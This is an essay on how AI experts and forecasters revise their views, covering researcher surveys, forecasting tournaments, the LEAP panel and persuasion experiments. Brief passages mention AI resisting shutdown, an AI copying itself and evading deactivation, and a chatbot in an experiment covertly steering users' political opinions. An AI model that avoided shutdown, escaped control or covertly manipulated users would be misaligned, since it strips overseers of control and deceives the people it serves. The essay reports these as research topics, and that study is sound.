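The physicist Max Planck thought that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up with it. People often shorten this to "science advances one funeral at a time." The psychologists are a counterexample to the strongest reading of this claim, since they lost much of their confidence in a finding within 18 months. But it is much easier to give up a single experiment than a theory on which one has built a reputation.

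Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested the idea by studying 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. They compared these scientists' subfields with similar ones whose leading scientists lived. After a death, the scientist's collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield than the comparison predicted, while scientists who had never worked with the deceased published 8.6% more. These newcomers mostly came from other fields and cited different literature. Their work was unusually influential, and the number of their papers in the top 1% for citations rose by about 38%.

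Azoulay and colleagues conclude that their results lend credence to Planck's remark. But they measured who published and had no record of what anyone believed. The newcomers may have held the same ideas all along and stayed away because challenging a famous scientist looked unpromising. Famous scientists don't seem to have kept them out by controlling grants or journals. A subfield can therefore change direction without any of its members changing their minds. Azoulay and colleagues also note that earlier studies found little support for the claim that established scientists accept revolutionary ideas more slowly than novices, and they warn against applying their own findings to fields with a different structure.

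Expert opinion in AI has shifted within a single year, which is too fast for deaths or retirements to explain. People joining the field could more plausibly explain the shift, and surveys can check this by questioning the same people twice.

### Surveys of AI researchers since 2016

The best-known shift came between two AI Impacts surveys that asked when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2022, the combined forecast gave this a 50% chance by 2060. When Grace and colleagues repeated the question in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, the 50% date was 2047. The 10% date moved less, from 2029 to 2027.

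The 2022 and 2023 surveys mostly questioned different people, so the change in forecasts doesn't necessarily show that researchers changed their minds about AI after seeing ChatGPT. The 2022 survey went to authors from two publication venues and the 2023 survey to authors from six. The wording of the question also makes a bigger difference than the passing of a year. When the researchers asked when every occupation would become fully automatable, which sounds like nearly the same event, the 50% date was 2164 in 2022 and 2116 in 2023. Respondents didn't converge either. Grace and colleagues attribute the 2023 forecast's narrower margin of error to the larger number of respondents.

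An earlier study, *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022), did recontact researchers who had taken the 2016 AI Impacts survey, and matched the forecasts of 49 of them. Their combined 50% date moved later between 2016 and 2019, from 2062 to 2076, though with so few people that could be chance. Over the same period, forecasts of many specific achievements moved earlier. For example, respondents in 2016 expected an AI to write a *New York Times* bestseller by 2059, while those in 2019 expected it by 2034. Researchers can evidently accept that AI is getting better at particular tasks without concluding that it will soon be able to do everything.

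In another round of the AI Impacts survey, in December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054, according to a review of recent forecasts by Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI (*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026). In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, about 28 years ahead of that estimate. Because the survey came before the announcement, it can't show how researchers responded.

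### Forecasts that events have scored

Whether someone *should* change their mind after a result depends on how likely they had thought it was. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament recorded its participants' forecasts on 172 questions. By mid-2025, events had settled 38 of these questions, including four about how well AI performed on specific tests. The table shows the probability that each group had given to what actually happened, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

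| AI test | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, but the superforecasters underestimated it more. The experts had assigned each of the four results between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters had. If the results were independent, multiplying these ratios would favour the experts' outlook by about 65 to 1. They weren't independent, because all four depended heavily on language models improving faster than most people had expected. Counting them as one surprise reduces the ratio to perhaps 3 to 1, which is enough to take seriously but far from decisive.

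The same tournament also gives a reason not to trust experts too far about their own subjects, because they were further off than superforecasters on green technology. The median expert forecast that a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 in 2024, and the median superforecaster forecast $4.50. It cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by then, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Experts expected faster change than superforecasters did in both AI and green technology, so part of their success on AI may reflect a general optimism about technology that happened to be right in that case.

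Across all 38 questions, the concerned experts and the risk skeptics were about equally accurate, and neither group beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters' accuracy also had almost no correlation with their beliefs about long-term risk, so neither group can claim that the results so far have vindicated it. The questions ranged from nuclear weapons to hydrogen prices, so the accuracy scores are an imprecise test of anyone's judgement about AI.

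Experts who don't change their minds after a striking AI result may be stubborn, or they may have expected it. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey in which people forecast that year's scores on five tests related to AI research. Their median forecast was mostly accurate. The typical respondent was a junior AI professional who expected human-level AI by 2040 and thought it might have terrible consequences. Such people had little reason to change their minds in 2025, because events went much as they had predicted.

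### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The tournament scores show who was surprised, but not whether they changed their minds. To find that out, researchers have to ask the same people again, as the Forecasting Research Institute has done since June 2025 with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel surveys experts and superforecasters, along with members of the public for comparison. Participants take the surveys seriously. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and together wrote more than 460,000 words explaining their forecasts.

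In the first survey, in the summer of 2025, panelists forecast how much AI will have affected society by 2040. They used a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, which places credit cards at level 7 (technology of the decade), electricity at level 8 (the century), agriculture at level 9 (the millennium), and the rise of humans at level 10. Each panelist divided 100% among the levels, from which the institute calculated an average. It repeated the question in April and May 2026, and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times.

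| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

About 74% of participants stayed within one point of their first forecast, but one point on this scale is the difference between credit cards and electricity, so this group could include people who changed their forecasts considerably. Forecasts moved more when measured by the level each person thought most likely. In 2025 the most common choice among superforecasters was "technology of the decade", and by 2026 it was "technology of the century". The share of experts who thought level 8 most likely rose from 38% to 53%.

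Individual forecasts also moved in both directions, which the averages don't show. Over the same nine months of AI news, 15% of participants raised their forecasts by more than one point and 11% lowered theirs by more than one. Some of this movement is probably noise, since few people can remember exactly how they divided 100% among ten levels the year before. But some may be real divergence between people who interpreted the same events differently.

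Superforecasters had been the most skeptical of the professional groups, and they moved about twice as far as the experts. This fits the idea that people were learning from results, because those whose forecasts had been furthest off had the most to learn. On some questions, superforecasters now expect faster progress than the experts do. The median superforecaster expects AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2028, and the median expert by 2030. But people also tend to give less extreme answers the second time they answer a question, which would raise the average of any group that began low. The public began lowest and barely moved, so this tendency can't be the whole explanation, unless the public heard less of the news.

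It is harder to say whether the panel moved far enough. Todd, who joined it in August 2025, has compared his forecasts with the results. He had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, higher than most panelists predicted. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He had also predicted 23% by the end of 2026 on a test of competitive programming, and AI scored 53% by the end of 2025. Panelists therefore had two large surprises to take into account before the spring survey.

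However, most forecasters had expected little effect on economic growth and employment by now, and Todd agrees they were right. The scale measures AI's effect on society, not its ability to solve problems. A panelist who thinks adoption will be slow could accept that AI's mathematics had improved years sooner than expected and still raise her forecast for 2040 only slightly. Someone who expects highly capable AI to transform society quickly should have raised it more. The average rise of 0.20 can't show which of these people are right, or even whether the experts followed their own assumptions, because the institute didn't ask beforehand how they would respond to such results.

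### A disputed question

*Introducing LEAP*, the announcement of the panel, reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress. A critic noticed that the survey had asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened, not how likely each scenario was. This objection applies to many expert surveys.

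The two can differ a great deal. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 10% chance of progress so fast that 80% of the panel would call it rapid. Otherwise she expects a borderline case that 17% of the panel would still call rapid. Her forecast of the percentage is

0.10 × 80% + 0.90 × 17% ≈ 23%

She would have given the reported answer while thinking that progress had only a 10% chance of being clearly rapid. The numbers would match only if every panelist were certain to choose the same scenario in the end. According to comments on the announcement, the institute revised its report after the criticism.

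The objection doesn't affect the comparison between 2025 and 2026, which used a different question. The institute also avoided the problem in a later question by asking for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert put this at 80% and, if it happens, expected it by 2050. These answers are probabilities, although they are about what a panel will say and not directly about the technology.

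### First-hand accounts

Personal accounts can show why someone changed their mind, which surveys rarely do. Todd's is unusually useful because he scored predictions he had written down beforehand. In March 2025 he argued that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, and some readers accused him of believing company hype. He now thinks he underestimated the pace of progress; he had given AI only a 7% chance of solving a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty by the end of 2027.

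Todd gives two reasons for his errors. First, AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, but he couldn't tell whether that would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new trend continued. Second, he misjudged how test scores grow. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. He had treated the rise from 2% to 4% as comparable to one from 10% to 12%, so he expected too little from models that still had low scores. He says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then became more accurate.

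Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project changed their minds because of a single report. METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI had caused most of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that this puts AI's contribution five months ahead of AI 2027, the group's own scenario of very fast progress. Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that AI would be good enough before 2029 for a company to prefer it to all of its human researchers. Everyone in the group now thinks this will probably happen in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress. They published quickly and accept that their model may contain errors, and the evidence behind METR's estimate was also uncertain.

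Stephanie Chan, who has worked in AI for ten years, signed *Pacing the Frontier* and wrote that the speed of progress keeps surprising her "no matter how often I update my predictions". A well-calibrated forecaster should find progress slower than expected about as often as faster. If progress keeps being faster than Chan expects, her updates have been too small, much like those of the psychologists. Todd made the same mistake when he took the midpoint between two trends. However, several surprises in a row are weaker evidence of a habit of updating too little if they all have the same cause, as the four AI results in the tournament did.

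All of these people already expected fast progress, and they came to expect it sooner. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, by contrast, is a prominent critic of claims about AI. In July 2025 he called an optimistic forecast about AI and mathematics by Google's former head Eric Schmidt "pure fantasy". By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of open mathematical problems, and Todd counts Schmidt among the few who had predicted it. Marcus was wrong about mathematics, but that alone doesn't show that he was wrong about AI's reliability elsewhere.

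Narayanan and Kapoor have accepted more of the new results but still think organisations will determine how quickly AI has effects. This follows from their worldview, though readers who want them to change their minds may find it evasive. AI's improvement at mathematics is evidence about what it can do, but only weak evidence about how quickly organisations will adopt it.

### Why published conversions mislead

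Someone who collected public statements about AI would probably conclude that experts are moving in one direction. Experts who have just changed their minds have a reason to write that others lack. Readers are also more interested in a skeptic whom AI has impressed than in an enthusiast who has become slightly bored with it, and a striking proof gives the skeptic an obvious occasion to write.

The LEAP figures show how large the distortion could be. Of the 264 people who answered twice, about 40 raised their forecasts by more than a point and about 29 lowered theirs by as much. If half of the first group and a tenth of the second wrote about it, readers would find 20 posts by people who had raised their forecasts, three by people who had lowered them, and none by the 195 whose forecasts had moved by a point or less. Increases would seem to outnumber decreases by nearly seven to one, when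 the actual ratio was about four to three.

Motives for publishing can distort the sample in other ways. Employees of AI companies may hesitate to write that they have become more worried, and safety researchers may hesitate to write that they have become less worried. Converts may also exaggerate how skeptical they used to be, because a dramatic change makes a better story. Written forecasts like Todd's guard against this exaggeration, but they don't show how many experts had the same experience.

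An expert's public change of mind can still be good evidence about the technology. If a mathematician who knows a problem well explains which step of a proof she thought no machine would find, other mathematicians can check the step themselves. But they can't tell from her account how common her reaction is.

### Whether views on risk have moved

Capability forecasts have moved much more than risk estimates in the surveys that asked about both. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for human-level AI moved 13 years closer, but the median probability of an outcome as bad as extinction stayed at about 5%. AI Impacts notes that this median has been at least 5% in every round it has reported since 2016. Zhang and colleagues got a median of 2% for "extremely bad" outcomes in 2019, from a different sample. Many respondents choose round numbers such as 5% or 10%, so a median can stay the same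 even when many people change their estimates.

There are almost no measurements to compare for more recent years. In May and June 2026, LEAP asked panelists to estimate the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's population dies within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the median expert's forecasts but gives no earlier measurement.

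| Deadline | If AI progress to 2030 is slow | If it is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These figures help explain why risk estimates might move so little. Suppose an expert accepts both forecasts for 2100 and, for simplicity, ignores anything between slow and rapid progress. If a run of impressive results raises her probability of rapid progress from 25% to 50%, her estimate of the risk rises from 4% to 6%. A risk skeptic might also think that rapid progress makes catastrophe five times as likely, but put the risk at 0.1% with slow progress and 0.5% with rapid progress. The same shift would then raise the skeptic's estimate from 0.2% to 0.3%, a change too small to appear in a survey that reported whole percentages. Both experts have changed their minds a great deal about capability and updated their risk estimates correctly given their own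 assumptions.

Expecting more from AI can also make people more hopeful. In the same survey where superforecasters raised their forecasts of AI's impact, 69.8% of them predicted a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts and 42% of the public. A person can think both that AI will probably do a great deal of good and that it has a 5% chance of killing a large part of humanity.

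An accident might change experts' minds more than a proof would. The median expert on the panel gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Even such an event might not bring experts' views closer together. Some panelists expected smaller disasters to lead governments to impose protective rules before anything killed 10% of humanity, so they might lower their estimate of the larger risk after an accident. Others would take the accident as a sign that people can't control the technology.

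### Whether events have met a skeptic's crux

An expert's wider view of AI may not depend on a prediction that turns out wrong. Marcus rejected a forecast that came true, but his critics can't accuse him of breaking a promise unless he had said that such a result would change his wider view. Similarly, the superforecasters in the tournament gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the mathematics olympiad by July 2025. When it did, they had good reason to expect faster progress, but they hadn't said that it would make them more afraid of extinction.

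The skeptics in the 2023 debate did name conditions for changing their minds, which makes them easier to hold to account. One was that evaluators report by the end of 2030 that AI can copy itself and evade deactivation outside a laboratory, though even that would raise the median skeptic's estimate only to 1%. The skeptics also said they would respond to a large rise in other superforecasters' estimates of extinction risk. The panel's forecasts for 2026 don't show whether that has happened, because they concern a catastrophe that kills 10% of people, a much lower threshold than extinction.

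Small differences in wording can decide whether an event counts. The panel's median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute ruled that the question remained open because Anthropic had already released the models. A skeptic who had named government intervention as a crux could reasonably say that her condition hadn't been met, though it would be equally reasonable for her critics to call that a technicality.

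Some tests can also support one side more strongly than the other. In the 2022 tournament, participants forecast whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential book about superintelligence, would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts' outlook by 9 to 1, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters' by only 99 to 91, because both groups thought that outcome very likely. A capability skeptic who is right will therefore need many uneventful years to gather strong evidence, while a single event could show that she is wrong.

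## What works when trying to persuade a technical expert

Persuasion research mostly suggests that contrary evidence does not harden people's views, although very little of that research tested experts on their own subject. People who argue about AI have often heard that it does. If this were common, it would be better to leave experts alone than to show them results they dislike.

### Whether evidence backfires

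In 2010, the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler described a "backfire effect" based on five experiments with students at a Catholic university in the American Midwest. The students read mock news articles in which a politician made a dubious claim, and some versions included a correction. In two of the five experiments, the correction strengthened the claim's hold on people already inclined to believe it. For example, conservatives who read that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction became more convinced that it did.

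*The Elusive Backfire Effect* (Wood and Porter, 2016) tested corrections on 52 issues with 10,100 people and found none that backfired by strengthening the mistaken belief. *Searching for the backfire effect* (Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer, 2020) reviewed the later research and noted that recent studies had failed to find the effect even where theory most predicts it. Some apparent cases may be measurement error. *Backfire effects after correcting misinformation are strongly associated with reliability* (Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues, 2022) found that backfire showed up mainly on survey items that people answer inconsistently from one time to the next. When answers vary like this, some people will by chance seem to believe a claim more strongly after a correction.

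Nyhan has changed his mind about how much the backfire effect explains. In *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions* (2021), he calls it "extremely rare in practice" and thinks false beliefs last because corrections help only a little, their effects wear off, and many people never see them. When Barack Obama released his full birth certificate in April 2011, more Americans accepted that he was born in the United States, but by 2012 acceptance had returned to its earlier level.

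### Opposed groups move in the same direction

Coppock (2021) argues in *Persuasion in Parallel* that the same facts and arguments usually move supporters and opponents of a policy in the same direction. He ran or reanalysed many randomized experiments on American political opinion and found small effects of similar size in both groups. In the 1979 death penalty experiment, both sides had reported more confidence in their original views after reading mixed evidence. Coppock and Andrew Guess repeated that experiment with a stronger design and found no backlash.

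In one experiment, Coppock and his colleagues tested 860 online workers and 518 policy professionals. The professionals, who included Washington staffers, journalists and lawyers, are fairly close to technical experts. Participants read a newspaper article in which Senator Rand Paul argued for a flat income tax, or read nothing, and then rated the policy from 1 to 7. The table shows how much higher the article's readers rated the tax than those who read nothing.

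| Sample | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Online workers | +1.13 | +0.54 |
| Policy professionals | +0.52 | +0.29 |

"Parallel" is a generous word for this, since Republicans moved about twice as far as Democrats. But no group moved away from the argument. The professionals moved roughly half as far as the online workers, perhaps because they had already heard the case for a flat tax, and ten days later less than half of that effect remained. (The shift among Democratic professionals is small enough to be chance.)

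Two groups can move in the same direction without coming closer to agreement. Republican and Democratic professionals began about 2.5 points apart, and both moved up by similar amounts, so the gap stayed about the same. A capability skeptic and an adopter who read the same benchmark report could likewise both raise their estimates and still disagree. Someone who looked only at the gap between them would miss that the report had persuaded both.

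Coppock makes an exception for messages about which groups support a position. Learning that Republicans in Congress back a bill tends to raise support among Republicans and lower it among Democrats. "Everyone serious in AI safety accepts this" and "real engineers don't use these tools" are both messages of this kind.

### Removing one ingredient at a time

Conversations with AI have shifted beliefs that many psychologists considered nearly immune to evidence, and their effects have been much larger than those of most corrections. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tried to find out why through two experiments with 2,193 American adults who believed a conspiracy theory. Each participant described the theory and their reasons for believing it. An AI model summarised the belief in one statement, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true).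 The AI then argued against the theory in a conversation with the participant, who rated the statement again afterwards.

The first experiment, with 1,290 people, compared this standard dialogue with seven variants. Each variant changed one thing that might have explained the effect.

| Version | Explanation it tests | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|---|
| Standard dialogue | | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | Deliberate persuasion | 11.6 |
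| AI told to be brief, which halved its word count | Sheer volume of information | 13.8 |
| Participants told it was a debate | Friendly atmosphere | 11.9 |
| Participants told the AI would try to change their minds | Apparent neutrality | 9.1 |
| Rated statement omitted the participant's own evidence | Narrow concessions about that evidence | 13.3 |
| Participants rated the belief before giving their evidence | Effect of having just explained it | 10.3 |
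| AI told to persuade without facts or reasoning | Evidence and argument | 3.8 |

Only the last change clearly weakened the effect, by about two thirds. Without evidence, the AI still told people that their theory was false, but it relied on analogies, stories and appeals to feeling, such as asking them to think of the victims of the September 11 attacks. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. Because that instruction removed facts, citations and logical rebuttal together, we can't tell from this experiment which of them matters most. The experiment was also too small to detect modest differences. If framing the conversation as a debate had reduced the effect by a quarter, for instance, the reduction could easily have gone unnoticed.

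The second experiment, with 903 people, tested whether the back-and-forth was necessary. Belief fell by 14.6 points after a full dialogue, 11.8 after a single message tailored to the participant's reasons, and 1.4 after a chat about something unrelated. Costello and colleagues estimate that the single message kept 79% of the dialogue's effect, with an uncertainty range of 58% to 101%. A tailored email may therefore have most of the effect of a long conversation.

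Across three experiments, the AI's effect on belief was about two points larger for each extra point of trust in AI on a seven-point scale, but belief still fell by nearly 11 points among people with fairly low trust. The AI also changed beliefs that people called very or extremely important to their view of the world. In the second experiment, these beliefs fell by 9.8 points more than in the control group. Less important beliefs fell by 14.7 points more than in the control group, but the difference between important and less important beliefs could be due to chance. A strong version of identity-protective cognition would predict much more resistance.

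### How much carries over to experts

These participants believed conspiracy theories and were not experts in a contested field. For many popular conspiracy theories, there is a lot of counterevidence that believers have never seen, and an AI model can retrieve the parts that address a particular person's reasons. A machine-learning researcher arguing with a colleague seldom has that advantage, because the colleague may know the same papers and no paper settles whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

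A minor result of the study was that people changed their beliefs less if they thought the counterarguments they had already heard were weak, which is probably how a veteran of the AI debate sees them. Having heard many counterarguments made no clear difference. After the full dialogue, the average participant's belief still stood at 66 out of 100, and only about 23% of those who began on the "true" side of the scale ended on the "false" side.

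Persuasion experiments also pay people to discuss a subject they might otherwise avoid. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 Americans a chatbot for everyday use. For some of them, the chatbot covertly argued against their opinion of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while one conversation openly about the subject moved it by 0.36. Chances to raise the subject were rare, and 40% of the people assigned to the covert version never had a conversation that mentioned basic income.

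The comparison is biased toward the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately and the effect may have faded later. Still, dropping hints into other discussions seems a poor substitute for asking a colleague to spend half an hour on the question. There is also little need to hide the purpose, since conspiracy believers changed their beliefs about as much when they knew that the AI's purpose was to persuade them.

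### Conversations with AI researchers in 2022

The most relevant evidence on AI experts predates ChatGPT. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, nearly all chosen from people who had submitted papers to two leading machine-learning conferences. Gates asked when they expected advanced AI and put two arguments to them. One was that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended. The other was that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being switched off.

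The researchers were split on both. Some expected ordinary progress to solve the problem, or thought that testing would catch faults before release. Of the 30 who said at some point that human-level AI would never arrive, nine also gave a date for it. At least some of them gave the date later in the conversation, which suggests they changed their minds. Five to six months after the interview, 51% said it had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work.

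Those are impressive figures for one conversation, but there was no comparison group, and a "lasting effect" could be in either direction. When Gates asked 58 people whether they had changed their minds about anything during the interview, 24 said yes. Gates tended not to ask those who seemed least likely to have changed their minds, so the share among all 97 could be as low as a quarter.

Gates and Collin Burns asked 28 machine-learning researchers to rate several introductions to AI safety (*What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling*, 2022). The researchers preferred technical pieces by people in their own field. A series of posts by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt came first, while essays by Ajeya Cotra and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which people already worried about AI tend to admire, came last. The researchers often complained that the readings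 were speculative or philosophical and lacked empirical evidence.

The ratings measured how much people liked a text, agreed with it and found it informative, but not whether it changed their minds. In Field's later experiment, respondents found Stuart Russell's text the most convincing, yet their views didn't measurably change. One commenter noticed that Steinhardt's series hardly mentions catastrophe, so it may have won because readers had less to accept. Another suggested swapping the authors' names to see how much of the preference was for high-status researchers, which Gates and Burns hadn't tested.

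### Messengers, listening and identity

If identity is the obstacle, it may help to choose a messenger whom the expert regards as one of her own. Nyhan recommends this for politicised science, and cites a study in which readers found an argument for genetically modified crops stronger when they learned that its author had once campaigned against them. By that reasoning, a former skeptic should be a good advocate for coding agents, although an expert could find the argument stronger and still not accept it.

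Endorsements have a worse record. *Endorsements vs. Information* (Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) reports ten experiments with 85,191 respondents during the COVID-19 pandemic. Messages about what leaders, experts or celebrities recommended split people by party, put them off, or had no effect. Information about benefits, when it worked at all, moved both parties by similar amounts. Vague source labels also seem to matter little. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), people read identical policy arguments credited to an AI, to a human expert or to nobody, and the AI label did not make the arguments less persuasive. Economists did respond to attributions, but they were judging statements by prominent members of their own profession, so the names gave them more information.

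Other popular techniques have produced null results:

- **Listening.** *Listen for a change?* reports 1,485 video conversations about unauthorised immigration. Careful, nonjudgmental listening improved people's opinion of the person talking to them but didn't make that person more persuasive. A story about an immigrant did reduce prejudice, with or without it.
- **Self-affirmation.** People write about a value they care about, so that an unwelcome fact will threaten their self-respect less. Eight research teams pooled 11 experiments on politics and found an average benefit of zero among the people it should have helped most.
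- **Tailoring to a group's values.** Gligorić, Van Kleef and Rutjens wrote messages to suit American conservatives, and these didn't change the readers' trust in scientists, according to *Preregistration*, the plan for a larger study of trust in climate scientists.

None of these experiments involved AI researchers, and the self-affirmation studies varied a lot in size and method. A colleague who listens well may also learn the expert's real objection, which the listening experiment wasn't designed to measure. Listening is worthwhile for that reason, but it doesn't replace having something to tell the expert.

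Changing what someone believes may not change what they do. Jan Voelkel and colleagues tested the ten most-cited strategies for talking about climate change on 13,544 Americans. Six shifted several attitudes by one to four percentage points, but none increased donations to environmental groups. In Stanford Graduate School of Business' *How to Talk About Climate Change Across Political Divides*, Voelkel compares such messages to a treatment that doesn't permanently fix the problem. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI got people to sign petitions and give money, but that there was no correlation between an AI's effect on attitudes and its effect on behaviour. An engineer might therefore accept that a coding agent works but never open it. She might also use it daily because her manager insists, even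 though she thinks it's overrated.

### Which explanation fits the person

The three explanations for expert disagreement call for different approaches. If a programmer says that coding agents are useless on large projects, for example, it helps to find out which explanation applies before arguing.

An expert's exposure to current tools and arguments is the quickest thing to check. She can say which agent she last used, when, and on what, and try to state the best case against her own view. If she last used an agent two years ago, or describes an argument that no adopter makes, she may just need the missing information. The conspiracy dialogues suggest asking for her reasons and answering those, rather than sending her a long reading list. If she uses current tools every week and can state the adopters' case well, she disagrees for a different reason, and more reading will only annoy her.

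Asking an expert what she would expect to see if she were wrong, and how likely that would be if she were right, can show whether she starts from different assumptions. If she doubts that AI agents can handle large projects, she might answer that a high benchmark score is nearly as likely either way, because benchmarks consist of small, tidy problems. More high scores won't change her mind, and given her assumptions they shouldn't. It is then more useful to ask which result would be much more likely if agents could handle large projects. If nobody can produce such a result soon, she and the person trying to persuade her may have to go on disagreeing, but they can at least say exactly where they disagree.

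Identity is the hardest to detect. One method is to show her how a study was done, ask how sound it is, and only then reveal the result. If she approves of the method until she learns that the agent did well, that looks like bias. But a surprising result is some reason to suspect a mistake. Suppose she thought the study was 80% likely to be sound, and that it would favour the agent with 10% probability if it was sound and 50% if it wasn't. After a result favouring the agent, she should think it only 44% likely to be sound:

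(0.80 × 0.10) ÷ (0.80 × 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.50) ≈ 0.44

It is fairer to compare an expert's reactions to two results that surprise her equally, one she would welcome and one she wouldn't. If she overlooks flaws in the welcome result but picks the other apart, her assumptions don't explain the difference.

With someone like that, it seems sensible to talk in private, to keep the claim narrow ("it can fix routine bugs" rather than "your skills are obsolete"), and not to demand that she admit she was wrong. These steps take little effort, though the null results are a reason not to expect much from them. The persuader also has to be honest. If the agent does threaten her job, reassuring her that it doesn't would be a lie, and she would probably see through it.

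Most people's attitudes will have several causes. A programmer can dislike what agents mean for her career, have good grounds for distrusting benchmarks, and have outdated knowledge of AI.

### A joint test of a coding agent

Suppose Ingrid, a capability skeptic, and Samir, an adopter, work on the same software team. They disagree about whether a coding agent can do most of the team's routine tasks well enough that nobody has to rewrite the code. Ingrid puts the probability at 10% and Samir puts it at 80%. Before testing the agent, they write down four things.

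A colleague will draw 20 routine tasks at random from next month's list, so neither side can choose tasks that favour its view. Because the tasks are new, their solutions can't be in the agent's training data.

Two reviewers will judge the agent's code alongside teammates' code, without knowing which is which. A task counts as a success if both accept the code unchanged and it causes no fault within 30 days. Samir will operate the agent because he has more practice, but his time will be measured and limited to 15 minutes per task. Developers in METR's study misjudged how much time AI saved them, so nobody's impression of speed will count.

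The test starts on 1 March with the version available that morning. Samir can't excuse a failure by appealing to the next release, and Ingrid can't discount a success by citing an older one.

Before seeing the result, the persuader and the expert agree on how likely each possible result is if the claim is true and if it is false, allowing for luck and lenient reviewers. They can then use Bayes' rule to work out how probable each of them should consider the claim once they see the result.

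| Successes out of 20 | Likely if true | Likely if false | Likelihood ratio | Ingrid moves from 10% to | Samir moves from 80% to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 7 | 5% | 50% | 0.1 | 1% | 29% |
| 8 to 13 | 35% | 40% | 0.875 | 9% | 78% |
| 14 to 20 | 60% | 10% | 6 | 40% | 96% |

If the agent succeeds on 15 tasks, Ingrid's odds go from 1:9 to 6:9, or 40%, so she can still reasonably think the claim is more likely false than true. If it succeeds on five, Samir's odds go from 4:1 to 0.4:1, or 29%, and he should stop recommending the agent for most routine work. A result in the middle would hardly change either person's odds. Both think there is more than a one in three chance of such a result, which is a good reason to plan a second round.

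If a second set of tasks also ended with 14 or more successes, and the two rounds were independent, Ingrid would reach 80% and Samir 99%. After two bad rounds, they would be at 0.1% and 4%. Two clear results that agree would settle most of a disagreement that could otherwise last for years.

The predictions are the hardest part to agree on, and much of the benefit comes from trying. Ingrid might object that tired reviewers approve nearly anything, so 14 or more successes would be 40% likely even if the claim were false. The ratio for that result would then be only 1.5, which would raise her estimate from 10% to just 14%. It is much better to hear this objection in February than in April. They can add stricter reviewers or a longer wait for faults until she accepts that a high score would be evidence for the claim. If no change to the scoring would satisfy her, she has at least made clear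 that this kind of test can't change her mind.

Afterwards, either of them may honestly report a smaller change than the one in the table, as the psychologists did when they read about failed replications. If Ingrid says 20% instead of 40%, Samir can ask what she has learned about the test since making her predictions. It would be a good answer if she had found out that a reviewer recognised the agent's style. If she has no good answer, her own predictions are a better argument than anything Samir could add.

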